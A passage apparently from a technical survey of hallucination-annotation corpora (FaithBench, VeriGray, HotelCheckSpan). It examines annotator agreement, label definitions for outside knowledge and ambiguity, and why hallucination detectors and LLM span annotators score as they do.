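These are apparently the values after discussion. In the first round, alpha could be as low as 0, presumably in the worst of the 16 batches, since Bao and colleagues don't give an overall figure. With FaithBench's mix of labels, annotators with an alpha of 0 would still agree on about 44% of summaries in the three-way comparison.

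Agreement reached by discussion doesn't measure reliability in the usual sense. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, requires annotators to work independently, "not communicating about their coding tasks", to learn whether other people with the same instructions would produce the same labels. After a discussion, two labels may match because one annotator persuaded the other or gave way. In the *Poseidon* record, the two annotators' notes are identical word for word, so one probably copied the other or they agreed on the text together, and their labels shouldn't be counted as two independent judgements.

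Discussion can still improve the labels, since an annotator who overlooked an error will usually accept it once a colleague points it out. The later alpha of 0.582 measures agreement after annotators had heard each other's reasons. They were free to keep their labels, so it is reasonable evidence that some disputes reflect different standards rather than oversights. It doesn't show how closely a new team would reproduce the labels. A first-round alpha for the whole corpus would be a better guide to that. A value of 0 in even one batch suggests that a new team might agree much less than the published figures imply.

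### Ten models from 2024 and earlier

The models are now old, but their results show how the extra labels can be useful. The table shows how many of each model's 75 summaries received each label, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Consistent | Benign | Questionable | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 29 | 6 | 7 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 | 5 | 36 |
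| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 13 | 16 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 8 | 10 | 40 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 23 | 4 | 6 | 42 |
| Phi-3-mini | 15 | 4 | 7 | 49 |
| Command-R | 6 | 6 | 12 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 12 | 5 | 6 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 5 | 4 | 55 |
| All | 175 | 74 | 77 | 424 |

Claude-3.5-Sonnet's rank depends most on which labels are counted. It ties for third if only unwanted hallucinations count, but drops to seventh, behind the much smaller Phi-3-mini, if every marked span does. In 16 of its summaries, the annotators found nothing worse than benign additions, which a corpus with a single "hallucinated" label would not distinguish from unwanted hallucinations.

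The rates don't describe these models in general, because Bao and colleagues chose the passages for their difficulty. With 75 passages, a gap of three summaries between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo means very little.

Some models hallucinated more on short passages than on long ones. Bao and colleagues examined a random sample of the errors on short passages and found that models often added information that was hard to check even with outside sources.

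### Why the detectors scored near chance

Bao and colleagues scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of clean summaries that it accepts. Guessing or giving every summary the same answer scores 50%. In the preprint, the best detector was GPT-4-turbo, with 57.65%. The published paper tests more detectors, and the best is RAGAS, with 62.31%. RAGAS uses GPT-4o to check a summary claim by claim.

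The detectors used to help choose the passages did poorly. True-NLI scored 50.99%, HHEM-2.1-Open 51.98%, TrueTeacher 52.87% and GPT-4o 56.18%. GPT-3.5-turbo, which appears only in the preprint's results, scored 44.91%, worse than guessing.

Selecting disputed summaries would produce low scores even for good detectors. Suppose two detectors are each right about 90% of summaries and make independent mistakes. As in the earlier calculation for FRANK's workers, they agree on 82% of summaries. Each is right about half of the other 18%, so both would score about 50% on a test made only of disputed summaries. Whatever their accuracy on other summaries, their average score on such a test must be 50%, because exactly one of them is right about each disputed summary. This holds separately for hallucinated and clean summaries, so their average balanced accuracy is also 50%.

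The effect is weaker with five detectors but still large. If each is right 90% of the time overall and their mistakes are again independent, each is right only 58% of the time on summaries that split them three to two.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found similar effects with a related method, which removes the test items that a chosen model answers easily, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. One of their tests asks whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing scores about 33%. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Filtering also lowered the score of the model used as the filter more than those of other models, and it made the ranking of models unstable.

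Phang and colleagues also found that human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items. FaithBench's selection method is different, but it could have the same side effect. If so, the low first-round agreement is partly due to the choice of passages, and annotators might agree more on ordinary summaries.

Selection can't explain every wrong answer. The detectors agreed on the *Poseidon* record, where all eight automatic scores favour "consistent", one only narrowly, but the annotators applied a stricter standard.

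Disputed labels partly explain the low scores of some detectors, but not all. Tamber and colleagues retested several detectors without the benign and questionable summaries. GPT-4o, with essentially the same prompt, rose from 56.18% to 62.5%. HHEM-2.1-Open and TrueTeacher each gained less than one percentage point, so they were also failing on the clear cases.

On FaithBench, HHEM-2.1-Open rose from 52.6% to 66.7% when Tamber and colleagues had it check individual claims instead of whole summaries. The same change made it worse on two of their three other corpora. Bao and colleagues had chosen FaithBench's passages by the detectors' verdicts on whole summaries, so checking individual claims may have avoided the selection effect. But AlignScore, which played no part in the selection, also improved on FaithBench. Checking claims separately may simply help when the error is one word in an otherwise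 accurate summary.

Bao and colleagues also report that for nine of 13 detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations classified as consistent. This mostly shows that the detectors were lenient on a corpus in which unwanted hallucinations are common. A program that classified every summary as consistent would make 501 mistakes, and 424 of them (85%) would be of this kind.

### Later uses of the labels

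FaithBench is used mainly for testing. Its licence, which Bao and colleagues spell out, forbids using the data to train commercial models, even indirectly.

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom had worked on FaithBench, used the annotations as examples for a language model that judges new summaries. Their method, FaithJudge, shows the model the other nine summaries of the same passage with their marked spans and labels. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on consistent and unwanted summaries, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. Different models often make the same mistake on the same passage, so the examples probably reveal some of the answers. The method also needs human labels for every passage, so it suits a leaderboard that reuses its passages but not a RAG system that keeps retrieving new ones.

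FaithJudge flagged 81% of the unwanted summaries and 13% of the consistent ones. The rates for the two middle labels were 57% for questionable and 40% for benign, so these labels do seem to pick out summaries that are harder to classify. But when Tamber and colleagues let the judge answer "benign" as well, it correctly labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries, even though it was given labelled examples for each passage.

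*SHAM-Bench* reuses 745 of the summaries but reduces the labels to hallucinated or not, which drops FaithBench's separate labels for harmless and disputed errors. About 15% of the words in these summaries are marked, compared with 3% in RAGTruth's news summaries. GPT-5-mini had the best span F1 of the five detectors tested, at 0.387, compared with 0.541 on RAGTruth's news summaries.

Vectara has since replaced the leaderboard's original passages with a larger, harder set. The old passages are still used elsewhere. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a new corpus on FaithBench's passages but discarded its labels because they found errors among those marked benign or questionable.

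## VeriGray: how much outside knowledge may count as support

Two careful readers can disagree about a claim because one of them knows something that the source leaves out. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person "to wear a green jacket" in 1963 and had six by 1986. A model's summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Masters winners receive a green jacket, so a reader who knows this may accept the claim as a paraphrase, while one who doesn't may mark it as baseless.

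RAGTruth's annotators would count the claim as a hallucination and could flag it "implicit_true", while FaithBench's might call it benign. Ding and colleagues released their corpus, VeriGray, in October 2025 and revised the paper that December. They give such claims a separate label, "out-dependent", defined so that both groups of annotators should choose it.

### The definitions

VeriGray labels whole sentences rather than spans. In the definitions, D is the source document, E is world knowledge from outside it, and s is a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ again stands for sufficient evidence, and D ∪ E is the document and outside knowledge combined.

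| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | A jet's "black box" was opened in Moscow on Friday, as the article reports |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but not explicitly | The 2021 athletics championships are not the first awarded without bidding (the article mentions that the 2007 event was too) |
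| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | A fight is Conor McGregor's eighth title defence (it is his opponent's) |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | A golfer's two holes-in-one tied a record (the article's record is a different one) |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Nicklaus won the Masters six times |
| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | A jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which might mean either of two countries' |

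A seventh label, "no fact", covers sentences such as an offer to tell the reader more.

Annotators use a decision tree to apply these conditions. The Nicklaus sentence makes factual claims, so "no fact" doesn't apply. The document doesn't establish the six Masters wins, because it never explains the jacket, but it doesn't contradict them. The annotator therefore searches the web and finds Wikipedia's page on Augusta National Golf Club, which explains what the jacket means. The page and the document together establish the claim, so the label is "out-dependent". If the annotator had found no support, the label would have been "fabricated". When a sentence has several plausible readings, the annotator goes through the tree once for each and uses "ambiguous" if the results differ.

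The definitions also determine how to label a sentence with several faults. FaithBench needed a severity ranking for this. If the document contradicts one part of a sentence, it contradicts the whole sentence. If one part is out-dependent and another is fabricated, the sentence is fabricated, because outside knowledge can't establish the whole.

Ding and colleagues assume that the document and outside knowledge never conflict. Without this assumption, a single false statement in the document could make any invented sentence out-dependent, because contradictory premises imply everything. The assumption excludes cases like the passage claiming that water has a smell, and it is unrealistic for RAG systems, which often retrieve outdated or wrong documents.

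The scheme also treats support and contradiction differently. Suppose a summary claimed that Nicklaus had never won the Masters. Only a reader who knows about the jacket can see the conflict, so the document alone doesn't contradict the claim. Under the definitions, the claim is "fabricated", the same label given to an invented detail that nobody can check.

"Out-dependent" covers two kinds of claim that a developer may want to treat differently. Knowing about the green jacket helps a reader interpret what the article reports. But if the summary had correctly stated Nicklaus's birthplace, that claim would also be out-dependent, even though it has no connection to anything in the article.

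### Two annotators and a web search

Ding and colleagues reused passages and model summaries from FaithBench and added summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. They left out documents that contradicted themselves or were less than twice as long as their summary. The corpus has 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences.

After training and a quiz on difficult cases, two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences. For every out-dependent sentence, they had to cite a reliable web page, such as a Wikipedia article or a mainstream news report. For every unfaithful one, they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. The corpus includes the saved web pages, so anyone can check whether a page supports the claim.

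Ding and colleagues report no figure for agreement between annotators. They write that two annotators evaluated each sentence, but also that a second annotator reviewed each label afterwards, so there may not be two independent sets of labels to compare. The missing figure is a serious gap because the corpus is meant to make annotation more objective.

The annotators labelled 63% of sentences explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 14% unfaithful (mostly fabricated), about 8% out-dependent and under 1% ambiguous. Out-dependent sentences therefore made up more than a third of those that the document didn't clearly support.

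A model's score depends heavily on how a developer treats these sentences. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 15% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A developer who accepts only what the document supports would put GPT-5's error rate at about 21%. Qwen3-8B had the highest share of unfaithful sentences, at 29%.

Claude-3.5-Sonnet had the fewest, at 3% of sentences, although FaithBench's annotators found unwanted hallucinations in about half of the model's summaries. VeriGray's summaries average about five sentences, so 3% of sentences would be at most about 15% of summaries. Part of the gap could come from the passages, since Ding and colleagues removed the shortest ones. Part could also come from a more lenient standard. They don't compare the two sets of labels on the summaries that both corpora contain, which would show how much each factor matters.

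### Four disputed labels in FaithBench

In an appendix, Ding and colleagues list four FaithBench sentences that they think the original annotators got wrong. Two of their corrections are convincing.

One passage describes the Booker Prize shortlist in the prize's 46th year, and a model's summary gave the year as 2014. FaithBench's annotators all accepted the sentence. Ding and colleagues correctly call it out-dependent, because a reader has to know which year was the 46th. FaithBench's own rules class a correct added date as benign, so the original annotators probably overlooked the addition.

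The second comes from the article about Nicklaus, which says that another golfer, Camilo Villegas, outdid him "on a day which saw five hole-in-ones, levelling the record from 2002". The summary said that Villegas tied the record with his two holes-in-one. Of FaithBench's four annotators, one called this benign and two called it questionable. Ding and colleagues label it fabricated, because the record was for five holes-in-one in a day. That is a much more natural reading of the article. "Benign" is hard to defend, because no general knowledge about golf makes the summary's claim true.

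The third correction is weaker. A passage reports Turkey's claim that a jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", followed by Russia's claim that the jet was shot down in Syrian airspace. In the summary, Turkey claims that the jet ignored warnings to leave Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all labelled this unwanted, but Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of "its". Turkey is the only country mentioned before "its", and the passage contrasts the Turkish account with the Russian one. VeriGray's own rules allow annotators to use their knowledge of language to interpret a document, and read that way, "its airspace" clearly means Turkish airspace, so the original label seems right.

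The fourth sentence could reasonably be labelled "out-dependent" or "ambiguous". A passage about an incident at a chemical plant mentions "another explosion in July 2013", and the summary calls this the "last" explosion there. Two of three FaithBench annotators chose "questionable". Ding and colleagues chose "out-dependent" because a reader needs outside knowledge to tell whether the explosion was the most recent. But that label's definition also requires that outside knowledge confirm the claim, and they don't say in their explanation that it does. "Ambiguous" would fit because "last" could also mean "previous".

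These four examples show that the new definitions leave room for judgement. The phrase about levelling the record could, at a stretch, refer to Villegas's achievement, yet that sentence got a single label while "its airspace" got two. The examples don't give an error rate for FaithBench, because Ding and colleagues picked them to illustrate a problem.

### Where language ends and the world begins

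"Out-dependent" is still better defined than "benign", which requires an annotator to guess what a reader would accept or welcome. An annotator who chooses "out-dependent" has to produce a page that supports the claim, and someone else can read that page and object.

The boundary with "fabricated" is less reliable, because a failed search doesn't prove that no support exists. An annotator who gives up after two queries will label a sentence differently from one who finds a supporting page on the fifth. But neither label requires annotators to judge the reader's tastes, and a later search can correct a wrong "fabricated" label.

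The line between knowledge of language and knowledge of the world is harder to draw. Ding and colleagues exclude vocabulary, grammar and the ordinary interpretation of speech from outside knowledge, since nobody could read the document without them. The Nicklaus article also uses "ace" for a hole-in-one, which they evidently treat as vocabulary. But to a golf journalist, wearing the green jacket is just as standard an expression for winning the Masters. A reader who knew neither expression could look up both, and it isn't obvious why only "ace" should count as vocabulary.

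Seo and colleagues encountered similar cases when they reviewed benchmark labels. They note that an annotator may not know, for example, that H₂O stands for water or that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A dictionary might well list both. An annotator who treats such a term as vocabulary would label the sentence as supported, perhaps even explicitly, while one who doesn't would label it out-dependent. The scheme has therefore replaced part of the old dispute with a probably narrower one about what counts as vocabulary.

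### The generic hearer

VeriGray's definitions respond partly to a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Under that standard, a statement is attributable to a source if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to the source, [statement]". The hearer may use simple reasoning. For example, if a source gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album, the hearer can affirm that, according to the source, he was 25 when it came out.

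The test has no clear result when hearers know different things. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system states that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. In VeriGray, the system's statement would be out-dependent.

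Ding and colleagues criticize the generic hearer for ignoring annotators' different backgrounds. This is a little unfair, because Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that culture and expertise will affect real judgements. They told annotators to apply the test strictly, without assuming anything beyond the text, and had five people judge each example. They also suggested that later users separate unanimous cases from disputed ones. Five votes can show that people disagree about a claim, but not whether the cause is missing knowledge, unclear wording or a slip. VeriGray's labels record a cause, but only if the annotators notice it. A golf fan who reads "green jacket" and thinks of the Masters may not notice that the article didn't explain the term. FRANK's workers overlooked unclear pronouns for much the same reason.

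*CLIFF* gives some idea of how well people agree when they have a rule about outside knowledge. Cao and Wang (2021) had two experienced annotators label spans in 600 news summaries, using a separate label, "world knowledge", for added content that Wikipedia confirms. In one summary, a model expanded a footballer's surname to "Wayne Rooney" and invented a match against Manchester City. "Wayne" counted as world knowledge and "Manchester City" as an error. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.35 for summaries of BBC articles and 0.45 for CNN/DM. These values cover all the span labels together, so they don't show how often the annotators disagreed about world knowledge. But they suggest that VeriGray's similar rule won't ensure high agreement by itself.

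Forbidding outside knowledge doesn't ensure that annotators agree, either. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers check claims against sections of Wikipedia articles and told them not to use world knowledge or other sources. The corpus later became AmbiFC. Agreement between workers, measured by kappa, was 0.36 overall and 0.52 for the articles' introductions. Workers disagreed over whether the text supported the claim or was neutral in 20,366 sections, and over whether it supported or refuted the claim in only 6,248. Some workers probably missed evidence in long sections, but others may have differed over how much they could infer.

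### Ambiguous wording

Fewer than 21 of VeriGray's 2,044 sentences are labelled ambiguous, which seems low. Seo and colleagues judged 159 of their 1,749 statements (9.1%) ambiguous, sorted these by main cause, and found another 6.7% mislabelled.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The document mentions a photographer called Richardson, and the statement names Terry Richardson |
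| Language | 29.6% | A company calls its tweet "a joke" and adds that "no offense was meant", and the statement has it apologizing |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the statement gives the matching Spanish letter, ñ |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document gives 197.9 pounds, and the statement has "around 198" |
| Other | 2.5% | |

Ding and colleagues argue that these causes reduce to the two that VeriGray covers, outside knowledge and language. Most of them do. Identifying Richardson, for example, takes outside knowledge. But rounding doesn't fit either cause very well, because 197.9 and "around 198" are both clear and the only question is how much precision to require.

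The shares aren't directly comparable with VeriGray's, because Seo and colleagues reviewed only statements on which a language model had disputed the benchmark's label. Even so, language caused nearly a third of their ambiguous cases, whereas in VeriGray out-dependent sentences outnumber ambiguous ones by at least eight to one. One likely reason for the difference is that people usually settle on one reading of a sentence without noticing the others. Two annotators working independently would sometimes settle on different readings and expose the ambiguity, but a second annotator who has seen the first one's label may adopt the same reading.

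According to *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), individual crowd workers can recognize ambiguity when they look for it, and ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels when they have to choose between support, contradiction and neither. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists checked sentences from meeting summaries for ambiguity that would affect a judgement of faithfulness. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous had a kappa of about 0.73, but two experts had made the final decision on each sentence, so the figure may not describe people working alone.

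Ambiguous items can also distort comparisons between detectors. OpenAI's o1 scored 9.4 out of 100 on Seo and colleagues' ambiguous statements, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5. On the clear statements, o1 scored 85.4 and Llama 67.2. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently, but their selection method may explain more. At least one strong model had rejected the label on each ambiguous statement, so similar models are bound to score poorly.

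Without examples in its prompt, o1 accepted 84% of the statements that were ambiguous because of missing knowledge. With nine worked examples, it accepted 53%. How a detector treats outside knowledge therefore depends partly on how the developer writes the prompt.

### Detectors, and GPT-5's several roles

Ding and colleagues first scored detectors only on sentences labelled faithful or unfaithful, excluding those labelled out-dependent, ambiguous or no-fact. The table gives recall and precision for unfaithful sentences.

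| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9% | 64.8% | 62.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 72.4% | 47.4% | 76.8% |
| Lynx 70B | 67.2% | 40.8% | 54.4% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 61.8% | 27.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.2% | 23.0% | 86.8% |
| ReDeEP | 57.6% | 67.9% | 19.2% |

General models that reason before answering did best, ahead of Lynx and MiniCheck, two models trained specifically to detect hallucinations. At its strictest setting, GPT-5 with web pages cleared over 60% of sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated, so a person checking summaries could concentrate on the rest.

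They also asked the general models to choose among all the labels. Every model had low recall on both out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. The prompt may partly explain the low recall on ambiguous sentences, because it defined "ambiguous" as having multiple interpretations and left out the annotators' condition that these lead to different labels. There were also few ambiguous sentences to test on.

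The models mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as faithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that annotators had saved for these sentences improved its precision on the "out-dependent" label but not its recall, so lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem. Ding and colleagues suspect that the models unknowingly use what they remember from training.

GPT-5's lead needs some caution because the model also helped to check the labels. Five models, including GPT-5, judged every sentence that the annotators had not labelled out-dependent or ambiguous, and the annotators reviewed any label that at least one model disagreed with. GPT-5's disagreements could therefore lead to changes in the labels, an advantage DeepSeek-R1 did not have. Seo and colleagues, who devised the original version of this check, excluded the four models they had used from their ranking to avoid such a bias.

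The bias could easily account for GPT-5's lead of 1.1 points over DeepSeek-R1. The corpus has only about 290 unfaithful sentences, so changing around half a dozen labels in GPT-5's favour would be enough. The bias is much less likely to explain GPT-5's 18-point lead over MiniCheck. Ding and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the labels from before the check and scoring every detector on them.

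## HotelCheckSpan: exaggeration and claims that cannot be checked

Unlike a news summary, which should be neutral, a hotel description is meant to attract guests, so its summary can exaggerate without getting any fact wrong. *HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood, 2026) presents the first corpus of span labels for such texts. Each example pairs one or more descriptions of a hotel with a summary in which people marked errors as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. The corpus also includes span labels from several language models.

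HotelCheckSpan appears to have grown out of *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers. That study applied the same error types to 496 "hotel highlights", one-sentence selling points that a model writes from a hotel's description. The hotel search site trivago, where Mahamood worked, shows such highlights to travellers, using a system that Kamath, Same and Mahamood (2024) built. The examples and figures below come from the 2025 study unless otherwise stated.

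### Three types of error

| Type | Definition | Description | Highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Contradicts the description, or makes a severe error such as a wrong place or number | The closest major airports are two in Istanbul | "Schiphol Airport" is a short drive away |
| Misleading | Uses information from the description in a way that changes its apparent meaning | The hotel is on the roof of a car park, surrounded by 10,000 m² of greenery | Guests can enjoy a "rooftop terrace and garden" |
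| Not checkable | Adds information that the description doesn't contain | A hotel in Tampa has friendly staff and an outdoor pool | The hotel is "pet-friendly" |

"Incorrect" corresponds to a conflict and "not checkable" to a baseless statement, but not exactly. The Istanbul description never rules out a drive to Schiphol, so a reader has to know that Schiphol is in Amsterdam to see that the claim is wrong. Under VeriGray's definitions, this claim would probably be "fabricated". The same highlight gives a drive time of 15 minutes, which is not checkable under the instructions because the description gives distances but no travel times.

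Promotional language makes these types harder to apply. Schmidtová and colleagues don't count phrases such as "a local gem" as errors, even when the description doesn't support them, because highlights are meant to be positive. But their instructions list quietness as a subjective quality that can be not checkable. The difference is presumably that traffic noise could disprove "quiet", while nothing could disprove "gem". Many advertising words fall between the two. "Relaxing", for example, might mean that a hotel has a spa, or it might have no specific meaning.

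The published annotator instructions don't explain where to draw this line. They give one example of an acceptable highlight, which praises a restaurant's Latin food as having "a modern twist". The restaurant's description mentions Latin fusion but nothing modern, so annotators had to infer that such embellishment was allowed.

### Workers who marked too much

Each of 124 crowd workers, all native English speakers from the UK or the US, labelled eight highlights and two test items. Two workers labelled each highlight, one from each of two groups whose instructions differed only in the wording of the checkbox for a highlight without errors. The wording had no significant effect. The labelling, including three pilots, cost nearly £800, or at most about 80p each time a worker labelled a highlight. Workers earned £8 an hour, plus £4.60 an hour if they passed the tests.

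Only a third of the workers passed both tests. One test was a highlight with the false claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Although 76% of workers marked an error, only 39% called it incorrect. The others may have chosen "not checkable" because the description didn't mention the river. The other test was a highlight that the researchers had carefully checked and found free of errors, but 49% of workers marked something in it.

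That is a higher rate than in the real data, where workers marked errors in 42% of highlights. One clean example can't establish a general rate of false alarms, but experts at the company reviewed 60 marked spans, 20 of each type, and found no error in 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported, despite advice to use the browser's search function. The published 42% is therefore probably too high.

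This also happens outside the hotel domain. Dušek (2026), in *How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs*, reports that in a study of texts written from structured data, only about half of the spans people marked were correct, even though the annotators were carefully selected.

### Soft and hard F1

Group A found no error in 288 of the 496 highlights and group B in 287. The totals are nearly equal, but the groups may have marked errors in different highlights, or marked different words in the same highlight.

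To compare the spans themselves, Schmidtová and colleagues calculate F1 both without regard to error type (soft F1) and only where the types match (hard F1). They describe overlapping spans as "matches", but the published scores evidently give partial credit for partial overlap, most likely by counting characters, as in the F1 defined earlier. Group B marked 154 spans on longer descriptions with a soft precision of 0.307, and no whole number divided by 154 gives that figure.

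Take the highlight "Enjoy breathtaking views from the rooftop terrace and garden, offering a relaxing escape." Suppose that four people label it as follows:

- Ann marks "rooftop terrace" (15 characters) as misleading.
- Ben marks "terrace and garden" (18 characters) as misleading.
- Cat marks "terrace and garden" as not checkable.
- Dan marks "breathtaking views" (18 characters) as not checkable.

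| Pair | Both find an error | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Yes | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ann and Cat | Yes | 0.42 | 0 |
| Ben and Cat | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Ann and Dan | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Ben share the seven characters of "terrace", so their F1 is 2 × 7 ÷ (15 + 18) = 0.42. Ben and Cat mark the same span but assign it different error types. All four annotators would count as agreeing if they only labelled the whole example "flawed". Schmidtova and colleagues also found that agreement on whole examples in HotelCheckSpan could hide disagreements about spans.

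In the 2025 study, soft F1 between the two groups was 0.34 for longer descriptions and 0.28 for shorter ones, while hard F1 was 0.20 and 0.11. Dividing hard F1 by soft F1 gives the share of jointly marked text to which both groups assigned the same type, about 59% for longer descriptions and 37% for shorter ones. If each group had assigned types at random, at its own overall rates, they would have matched about 38% of the time. So on shorter descriptions, the groups agreed on the type of jointly marked text about as often as chance would predict.

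### GPT-4o marked nearly everything

Schmidtová and colleagues gave the same task to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Google's Gemma 3. The table shows how many of the 496 highlights received each label. A highlight can have more than one type of error.

| Annotator | No error | Not checkable | Misleading | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 288 | 87 | 98 | 39 |
| Group B | 287 | 118 | 85 | 30 |
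| Gemma 3 | 347 | 11 | 96 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 172 | 121 | 199 |
| o3-mini | 492 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

GPT-4o marked errors in 96% of highlights, often for nonsensical reasons. The few errors marked by o3-mini, in fewer than 1% of highlights, were accurate. Gemma 3 came closest to the human totals but rarely used "not checkable". Both Gemma 3 and o3-mini caught the Hudson River error.

The models' prompt defined a misleading fact only as one that is "misleading in the given context", without the explanations and examples that the workers saw. The researchers also gave GPT-4o a more lenient prompt, which explained that omissions, rounded numbers and stronger adjectives were not errors and included an example of a correct highlight, but GPT-4o then marked even more.

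The paper concludes that no model reached the level of agreement between the two human groups. That is true for longer descriptions, but not for shorter ones:

| Pair | Longer: soft F1 | Longer: hard F1 | Shorter: soft F1 | Shorter: hard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A and group B | 0.340 | 0.199 | 0.284 | 0.106 |
| Group A and GPT-4o | 0.192 | 0.092 | 0.270 | 0.147 |
| Group B and GPT-4o | 0.263 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.104 |
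| Group A and Gemma 3 | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.197 | 0.074 |
| Group B and Gemma 3 | 0.162 | 0.039 | 0.225 | 0.095 |

On shorter descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with group A about error types more than group B did. This is only weak evidence in GPT-4o's favour, because it marked roughly twice as much text as either group and so was bound to overlap with many of their spans. The result mainly shows how little the two human groups agreed with each other. A model that marked only real errors would also score poorly against these labels, because about half of them are wrong.

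All three models are now old, and the task may matter as much as the model. Jing, Billa and Godbout found in *On A Scale From 1 to 5* that GPT-4 could accurately judge factual consistency on four travel-industry datasets when it scored a text rather than marked spans in it.

### Word overlap and business risk

Schmidtová and colleagues separately tested automatic measures on whole-highlight labels from Kamath and colleagues. Thirty people had judged each of 120 highlights, and 19 to 22 judgements per highlight remained after the researchers removed everyone who failed a test item. They used the percentage of people who saw an error rather than a majority vote. Nearly everyone noticed blatant errors but people disagreed about subtle ones, so the percentage also gives some idea of how obvious an error is.

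The simplest measure was the overlap between the words in the highlight and the words in the description. Its rank correlation with the human percentages was 0.63. The best result was only slightly higher, at 0.67, and came from a recent model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Older models of that kind reached at most 0.18. Word overlap works because an invented feature usually introduces new words. "Hudson" and "Jersey", for instance, don't belong in a description of a Dubai hotel. It fails when the highlight reuses the description's words but changes the meaning, as when "pets are not allowed" becomes "pets are allowed".

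Word overlap had a correlation of only 0.17 with the span labels, and the best model had one of 0.22. Part of the drop must come from the labels, since two unreliable workers give a much noisier measure than the average of twenty people. The highlights also came from a different model. For misleading statements, the two correlations were 0.09 and 0.06. Low values are expected for an error that reuses the description's own words, but the values for incorrect statements were just as low. The correlation of 0.63 is therefore evidence that word overlap can rank highlights by how many people will object to them, but not that it can find a particular error.

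The experts who reviewed the 60 marked spans also estimated how much each error might harm the business. Of these spans, 32 contained no error. The experts rated 13 as low impact (customers were unlikely to complain), 13 as medium (customers might complain without asking for compensation), and two as high (claims for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation were likely). Incorrect statements most often had a higher impact, followed by uncheckable ones.

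This ranking of the three types is tentative because only 15 spans were rated medium or high. It also measures the risk to the company rather than to the traveller. A traveller who expected a garden and found a strip of grass beside a car park may be disappointed but never write to the company, and the error would still count as low impact.

### An error of support or of emphasis

"Misleading" covers several different problems, and most of the study's own examples are failures of support. The Düsseldorf description puts the hotel on a roof but mentions no terrace, so "rooftop terrace" is a baseless statement made from the description's words. If a description mentions a pool table and the highlight lists "a pool", the highlight is supported in one sense of "pool" but not in the sense most travellers will have in mind. Calling an attraction 10 km away "close" is a different problem, because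 everyone agrees on the distance but not on what "close" means.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), which all three researchers behind HotelCheckSpan co-wrote, uses a broader definition, in which a misleading statement can be technically true but leave out important information or distort the context. Suppose a description states that two of a hotel's eighty rooms face the sea, and the highlight reads "Wake up to sea views". The description supports the highlight, since some guests can do that. But a traveller will probably conclude that an ordinary booking comes with a sea view, which the description does not support.

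In the notation used earlier, let c be what the highlight literally states and c* what an ordinary reader takes from it. An error of emphasis is then a case where

R ⊨ c but R ⊭ c*

The terrace fails the first condition, so it doesn't need a separate label. The sea view meets both. The main problem with leaving out "misleading" is that annotators who check only literal support would mark the sea view as faithful, and a detector trained on their corpus would learn to accept similar statements. Annotators who do notice such a statement would also have to force it into another type or ignore it, and they would do this inconsistently.

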